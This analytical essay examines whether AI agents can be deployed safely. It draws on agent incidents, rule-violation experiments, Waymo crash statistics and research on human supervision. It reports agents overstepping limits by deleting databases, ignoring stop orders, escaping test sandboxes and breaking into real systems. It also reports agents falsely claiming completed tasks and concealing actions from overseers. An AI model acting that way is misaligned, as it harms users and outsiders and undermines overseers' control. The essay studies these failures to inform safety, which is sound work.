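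The missing safeguard was a limit on the agent's permissions. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the software would still carry out a deletion. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. As of June 2026 nobody had published a formal investigation, so what is known comes from the customer's posts and Replit's response.

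An agent can also be hard for its owner to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described letting OpenClaw sort her email. OpenClaw is a free program that gives a language model control of a person's computer and accounts. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it started deleting messages and kept going when she ordered it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it.

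Yue said the agent had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise the earlier part of the session to save space, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This explanation comes only from Yue, but it fits the experimental evidence described below. The practice inbox was too small to trigger the failure, so her test, like a hospital's test on tidy records, did not reproduce real conditions.

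Restoring from a backup is a standard fallback, but it fails if the agent can reach the backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry that software wrote from news reports, describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform. It deleted the company's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database records another case in the operator's own words. A man who ran an online course platform didn't notice that his agent had replaced a file describing his current systems with an older version. Several steps later, the agent ran an ordinary command that removes whatever the file lists. Because of the earlier error, the command destroyed his live database and everything around it.

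The harm in these cases was lost data, lost time and angry customers. Some of it was reversible, and nobody was hurt. All four agents had permission to delete things that their work didn't require them to delete.

### Agents that broke out of tests

The most serious known incidents with AI agents in 2026 began in tests. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity inside its systems until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

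METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Russell says the agents went to steal information that would help them do well, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exam's scoring worked, rather than to take the answers. Either way, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did so while pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI's limits and monitoring both failed.

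In June, agents also broke into the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions the break-in among several that became public months later.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause: the company had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Checking that a test is cut off from the internet is a very basic safety measure. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations, and by September the Hindustan Times counted four incidents. One model that was supposed to attack a fictional company instead reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Another compromised the accounts of unrelated people before it stopped. A third uploaded a malicious software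 package that real systems then installed. In the fourth incident, a model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that none of the 19 unauthorised actions it identified had caused harm.

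These cases are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell. The institute had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the assignment in every cybersecurity test was to break into something. Deployed agents have other tasks and more restrictions. But running hundreds of agents that can break into computers is itself a consequential task, whatever the reason. Testing can harm outsiders in other industries too, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic probably know more about the dangers of their models than anyone else, but they had not contained the models. Both later paused some of their work.

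### What experiments add

An accident report can't establish how often a failure happens or what would have prevented it. Experiments can provide better evidence on both, but they are less realistic.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the most realistic of three recent studies, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file storage, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some of the researchers tried to cause trouble and others made normal requests. The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. The study also records some attempts to cause trouble that didn't work. It shows that agents can fail in these ways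 outside a simulation, but the eleven cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) measured how agents' behaviour changes when following a rule means failing at the task. In one scenario, a traveller urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9:00, a rule forbids air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent searched for trains, confirmed that none would arrive in time, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request wasn't urgent, it reported that no permitted route existed.

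Jiang and Tang measured agents' safety as the share of applicable rules they followed at each step, averaged over the task. Under high pressure, the safety score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 71% to 55%, while the share of tasks in which it reached its goal rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success. Their results only partly support this, because the safety score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell further, from 69% to 47%, and it also succeeded less often. Repeating the rules prominently didn't prevent the decline in safety. Keeping signs of urgency away from the part of the agent that makes plans reduced the drop in Gemini's safety score from about 22 points to about 12. The tasks were simulated, and the newest of the five models dates from 2025.

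In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated three possible causes that occur together in real accidents. The first is goal pressure, such as a deadline. The second is lost constraints, which they created by replacing the agent's record of its session with a summary that left out what it was forbidden to do. The third is unsafe opportunity, where a forbidden action was technically possible. They tested every combination of the three on five models and six kinds of office and technical work, five times each, for 1,200 simulated runs. The agent always had a legitimate task and a permitted way to complete it. They counted a violation only if an unauthorised action had an effect in the simulated environment.

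| Rules in the agent's record | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No | 0% |
| Present | Yes | 9.33% |
| Missing | No | 0% |
| Missing | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros are unsurprising, since an agent can't take an impossible action, so the more informative comparison is between 9% and 55%. Deadlines and similar pressure mattered less, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was possible.

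Ying and colleagues then tested ten other kinds of work, each with pressure on the agent and an opportunity to take a forbidden action. When the summary left out the rules, agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. When the summary included the rules and everything else stayed the same, they committed none. In one task, an agent prepared to return a company's software to an earlier version but needed a manager's approval to proceed. When the summary omitted this requirement, the agent went ahead in all 25 runs.

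The experiment makes Yue's explanation of her email accident plausible. It doesn't show how often such accidents happen, because the researchers deliberately removed the rules, and real software may rarely lose them. Even when the rules were visible, agents broke them in 9% of the relevant runs in the first experiment. Ying and colleagues call every violation a "loss of control", a much weaker sense of the term than Bengio and colleagues use, because people may still be able to stop an agent that has lost the instruction to wait for approval.

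The two studies seem to disagree about pressure, probably because Ying and colleagues always left the agent a permitted way to succeed, while Jiang and Tang built tasks in which the rule blocked the obvious way to succeed, and sometimes every way. If so, a deadline alone is not very dangerous, and the risk is greatest when obeying a rule means failing at the task. A hospital that tells an agent to clear a backlog of prescriptions by noon and to get a pharmacist's approval for each one should make sure enough pharmacists are on duty.

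### How many incidents have there been?

By October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deletions of files and databases, break-ins, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes an archive of 354 records, of which 127 involve confirmed harm. The rest include research findings, policy announcements and software flaws. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total. That is more than ten times what the Vienna database recorded in over four years. Such a large difference must come mainly from what each group counts as an incident.

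Even careful collections miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared the entries with "agent" in their titles in two general databases of AI incidents. One database had 20 such entries and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both.

Kumar and colleagues' registry is the most useful for judging the danger argument because it separates real harm from demonstrations. Of its 487 records, 184 involve real harm. In 92 records the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did harm. Many security tests for agents cover only attacks, so they would miss failures like the deletion at Replit. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

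Real harm is more common in the registry's records of fully autonomous systems, but much of this pattern may come from how the records were collected. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval, 24% for partly autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of autonomy, because many records of less autonomous systems come from researchers who found a flaw before anyone exploited it, while records of fully autonomous systems more often come from actual failures. In a separate check on the whole registry, they gave each group the same mix of sources, and most of the trend disappeared, with shares of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

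None of these collections counts the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so they can't supply the failure rate that an organisation needs for its own kind of task. Thirty incidents could mean that agents are very safe or that few people use them for anything important. For scale, agents took roughly 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls, which covered only part of the company's traffic. Most of those actions presumably did little or no harm.

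The true number of harmful incidents is certainly higher than the recorded number. A hospital that finds a wrong dose in a patient's record, for example, may never learn that an agent entered it. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which agents misbehaved, according to Digital Trends. Many had not been disclosed, and some were routine internal tests. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* covers an analysis of 59 public incidents by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against them. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

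The record is also skewed towards testing. Only 2% of reported incidents with AI systems of all kinds happened before deployment, according to MIT's *incident overview*, but the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. Agents in ordinary use may be less dangerous because they have fewer capabilities and permissions. Incidents in testing may also be more likely to be reported, because AI developers keep detailed logs and face public scrutiny, while a small firm that loses its data has little reason to announce it.

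### Which premises do the cases support?

The cases confirm the accident argument's first premise, that any system will sometimes take a wrong action, and its third, that an autonomous system can act faster than people can correct it. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, and Yue was watching her agent when it started deleting her email.

Older automation strongly supports the second premise, that some wrong actions cause serious and lasting harm. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, killed 346 people. The evidence from AI agents is thinner. None of the agents described above controlled a hospital's records or a power grid, and none killed anyone. It's reasonable to infer from the stakes of such tasks and agents' known error rates that they would do worse harm there, but these cases don't test that inference.

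The fourth premise, that safety work prevents harm, is the hardest to establish from accidents. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a missing safeguard, but they rarely examine firms that lacked the same safeguard and had no disaster, or firms whose safeguards worked. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held. Knight's case is still persuasive because the mechanism is clear. An automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the trading almost immediately. Ying and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed one safeguard and kept the rest of the situation the same. Nobody has made that comparison across real organisations, so there is no figure for the "much more likely" in the argument's conclusion.

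The cases support the loss-of-control argument's premise that some AI systems act against what people want. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the attack on Hugging Face, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or report.

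No known case tests the argument's final premise, that people will one day find it impossible or too damaging to take back control. OpenAI's agents were out of control for days before the company contained them. Airlines grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months while passengers flew on other aircraft.

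## Are autonomous systems sometimes safer than people?

People who make the accident argument usually compare an AI system before safety work with the same system afterward. Anyone deciding whether to use the system also needs to compare it with the people who do the job now, who get tired, misread labels and sometimes drive drunk.

Comparing an autonomous system with people can give a different answer from comparing it with a safer version of itself. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year on some route, a hastily built autonomous system would injure 60, and a carefully tested version would injure 20. The hasty system would prevent 40 injuries a year compared with human drivers, but cause 40 more than the tested version. Those who think the danger is overstated rely on the comparison with people. They add that delay leads to more deaths wherever an autonomous system is already safer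 than people, and that organisations are slow to hand over high-stakes work anyway. Driving is a good test of the comparison with people because governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. It also estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

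The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If we treat the human rate as known, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. For crashes with any injury, the interval is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because it is based on about 183 Waymo crashes.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes that injured someone:

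| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

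Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which probably explains the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because the American road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

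The benchmark includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in each condition. It also lacks public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whose work its cars most directly replace.

### An independent check

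The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, paid for a separate study. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes that met their other criteria, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22%.

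Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into them 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The check is only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, and two of the study's authors had written a checklist of research methods with Waymo employees. The companies also wrote the crash descriptions, which may be misleading. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read similar descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these. Teoh and his co-authors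 may have been harder to mislead, because at least two of the three had to agree on each case, but they relied on the same kind of text.

The choice of human benchmark greatly affects how safe autonomous cars appear. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas that may be easier to drive in.

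The reduction falls to 55%, which is still large, if we compare Waymo's own injury rate across all its cities (0.67 per million miles) with the IIHS rate for human drivers (1.49). This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, whose count includes injuries too slight for most people to report. It also mixes different years and cities.

Injuries fell partly because some automated cars had no one in them to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Jang, who studied several companies, found that 28% of automated cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the automated car had someone in it, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain why there are fewer crashes, however. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes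 that set off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The complaint is fair in Waymo's case, because its record is strong evidence that an autonomous system can do a consequential task more safely than people.

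### Autonomy with safety work

Waymo did a great deal of safety work first, and expanded slowly. In 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million. Before releasing new software, the company tests it against set criteria and prepares a safety case. In a confusing situation, a car can request information from a person at a remote centre. The cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

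Waymo has also restricted its cars after deployment. In May 2026 it paused freeway trips to improve how the cars handle construction sites. According to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company gave up revenue to deal with a problem before it led to a recorded crash there.

Waymo's results support autonomy with testing, limits, monitoring and a fallback. They don't show what would have happened without these safeguards, so a hospital that gave an agent control of its live records after a week of testing could learn very little from them about its own risk.

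Other companies' results are less reassuring, but also harder to measure. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later closed. Teoh and colleagues couldn't compare Cruise's crash rate with Waymo's because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage, so Waymo is probably not typical.

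Waymo's good average safety record doesn't rule out serious problems. CBT News reports several recent recalls, and federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school, causing minor injuries.

Fatal crashes are too rare for even this much driving to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars drove the study's 50 million miles without a death, but they would have had about a one in three chance of doing so even if they were as deadly as human drivers. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

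The record of millions of uneventful miles contains even less evidence about failures that would affect the whole fleet, such as a faulty future software update or an attack on the company's servers.

### What a year's delay would cost

If an autonomous system is already safer than people, every extra month of testing keeps the more dangerous option in use. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this choice. In the model, deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

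An example shows how large the cost could be. Suppose a regulator stops Waymo's service for a year to allow more testing, and make three assumptions:

- Waymo's cars would have driven 4 million miles a week, roughly the figure that Waymo gave in March 2026.
- Human drivers drive all of those miles instead.
- Those drivers crash as often as the ones in Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have continued to crash as rarely as before.

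The year's driving comes to 208 million miles. In Waymo's data, its cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers do. The delay would therefore lead to about 42 more of these serious crashes, and roughly 640 more crashes with any injury. If the drivers who replaced Waymo were only half as likely to have a serious crash as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, there would be about 20 more serious crashes instead of 42.

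The regulator would have to weigh this against the harm that a year of testing might prevent. If the testing had a 1% chance of finding a hidden flaw, that flaw would have to be one that would cause about 4,200 serious crashes for the delay to break even. With a 10% chance, the figure would be 420. On these assumptions, a complete halt is hard to justify without a specific reason to suspect a large flaw. A narrower limit, such as Waymo's pause on freeways, gives up much less of the safety benefit and can target the part of the service that causes concern.

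The calculation depends on already knowing that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes. Delaying an untested system might make no difference or even save lives. Someone who wants to skip testing because delay leads to deaths therefore needs evidence that usually comes from testing.

A hospital could gather that evidence without waiting years. It would need to know how often its staff and the agent each make errors in the same kinds of records, how serious those errors are, and how many someone catches before they reach a patient. For a few months, it could let the agent propose changes, require a pharmacist to approve each one, and count the errors. Developers of driverless cars similarly put a human driver behind the wheel during early testing. If the agent proved better than the staff, insisting on perfection before relying on it would put patients at risk.

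### Do organisations hold back on their own?

The accident argument matters less if organisations rarely give AI systems consequential tasks before the systems are ready. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in detail that this is the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They argue that rapid progress in inventing AI methods doesn't guarantee rapid progress in developing useful products or in adopting them, because people, organisations and laws have to change too.

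Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research, they compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old. They give safety as a major reason, since it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

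One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in a hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think this caution would stop many badly designed systems before they became dangerous. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. They argue that a system must behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that takes instructions too literally would never get that far. If they are right, this weakens both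 the accident argument and Hendrycks's story about companies granting AI systems more and more power.

Recent figures on companies give this view some support. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, a share no higher than a year earlier. Irreversible actions were also rare in Anthropic's sample, which suggests that most agents still do fairly low-stakes work.

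McKinsey's figures can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies waited for proof before adopting agents, the share reporting higher earnings should have risen with or before adoption. Instead, many seem to be expanding their use of agents in the hope of benefits they haven't yet seen. An increase from 27% to 40% in one year also isn't slow. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and its headline numbers don't separate an agent that books meetings from one that edits medical records.

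Agents may also spread faster than earlier technologies because they need little new equipment. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings and the order in which people worked. An agent can run on a computer that an employee already has, using that employee's password. A hospital still has to satisfy regulators, train staff and connect its old databases, so some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe remain. But an employee can bypass many of them by giving an agent access to a work account without asking anyone.

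The sepsis tool is also an awkward example for their case. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it to help decide which patients needed urgent attention when researchers at the University of Michigan published the unfavourable results in 2021. The hospitals hadn't waited for an independent test. The tool only raised alerts and left treatment to doctors and nurses, who could ignore a false one. They would not have that chance with an agent that had permission to change prescriptions.

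*AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, before the most serious incidents with AI agents, which expose a gap in its paperclip example. Yue wrongly trusted an email agent because it had passed an easy test. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. Keeping unproven systems away from consequential tasks works only if the tests resemble real use and the systems can't cause serious harm during testing.

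Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that most hospitals, banks and power companies will move slowly, but they attribute this caution partly to regulation, fear of accidents and the difficulty of proving that complex systems are safe. An organisation that holds back for these reasons is already acting on the accident argument. If its managers stopped believing that hasty deployment was dangerous, they would have less reason to wait.

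## Can human supervision make up for missing safety work?

Organisations usually answer the accident argument by keeping a person in charge. If a pharmacist can stop a hospital's agent, it seems to matter less that nobody tested the agent on untidy records or limited its permissions. How much less depends on how many errors the pharmacist catches. In the earlier example, 100 of an agent's 10,000 monthly prescription changes are wrong. A pharmacist who catches 90% of those errors lets 10 through each month, while one who catches half lets 50 through.

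Research on factories, cockpits and cars suggests that people catch fewer errors than designers assume, especially when the automated system is nearly always right.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In the industrial plants and aircraft the paper discussed, operators were usually left to watch the system and take over when it failed.

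Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced plant operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time for that.

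In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions as they happen, a job Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

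She also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience the first ones had gained by running the plants manually. A hospital could face the same problem. Pharmacists who have corrected thousands of records know which mistakes to look for, but those who join after the agent takes over may never learn this.

### Automation bias

People can also miss errors while paying attention, because they trust the machine more than their own judgement. This tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when other evidence contradicts it, is called automation bias.

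In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays and showed them a suggested category for each, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the X-rays. When it was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. A real system would probably make fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad suggestions but not how often those suggestions would harm patients.

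An automated aid can also lead people to overlook problems that it doesn't flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to flag. Students without the aid caught more of these events because they had to check the instruments themselves.

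### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras, and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each switch. As a result, it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

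The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver was meant to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The driver had looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards it for 34% of the driving time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

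It also criticised Uber for decisions that left the car more dependent on her attention:

- The Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.
- About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to test more cars.
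- Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. It knew that some drivers used their phones, having caught 18 of them in the year before the crash.

In the Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so supervision can deteriorate as a system improves. Suppose the hospital's agent improves from 100 errors in its 10,000 monthly changes to 10. If the pharmacist comes to trust it and catches only 30% of the errors instead of 90%, 7 errors still reach patients each month, compared with 10 before.

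Uber later put a second person back in its cars, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the driver's help.

### Who takes the blame

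In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human often takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

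Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

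The idea fits Three Mile Island better than the Tempe crash. Uber's driver could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But it was Uber that chose to disable the car's automatic emergency braking, have her work alone and leave the recordings of drivers unwatched.

Elish's argument also helps explain why organisations that want to avoid other safety costs find supervision attractive. Paying one person to watch a system is often cheaper than redesigning it, and that person may take the blame if the system fails.

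### Rules that require a human

Many governments now require human oversight when public bodies use algorithms to make important decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

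Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency that might otherwise have to justify using an inaccurate system can say that a person makes the final decision. The public feels protected, and both the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee when something goes wrong.

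One reply is that an imperfect check is better than none. That is true if the agency would use the same algorithm anyway. But if it adopts a worse algorithm or drops other safeguards because a person will review the results, requiring that review can increase harm. It is hard to tell which happens more often, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the requirement.

Green's proposal would still allow human oversight of algorithms, but agencies would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Before relying on pharmacists to catch an agent's errors, a hospital could similarly measure how many they catch.

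His evidence mostly concerns officials who receive a recommendation about one person, such as a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Supervising an AI agent is different, partly because the agent may make hundreds of decisions in a session and can carry them out itself.

### How people supervise AI agents

The best data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's study of its own products. It found that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of the agent's steps run without intervening.

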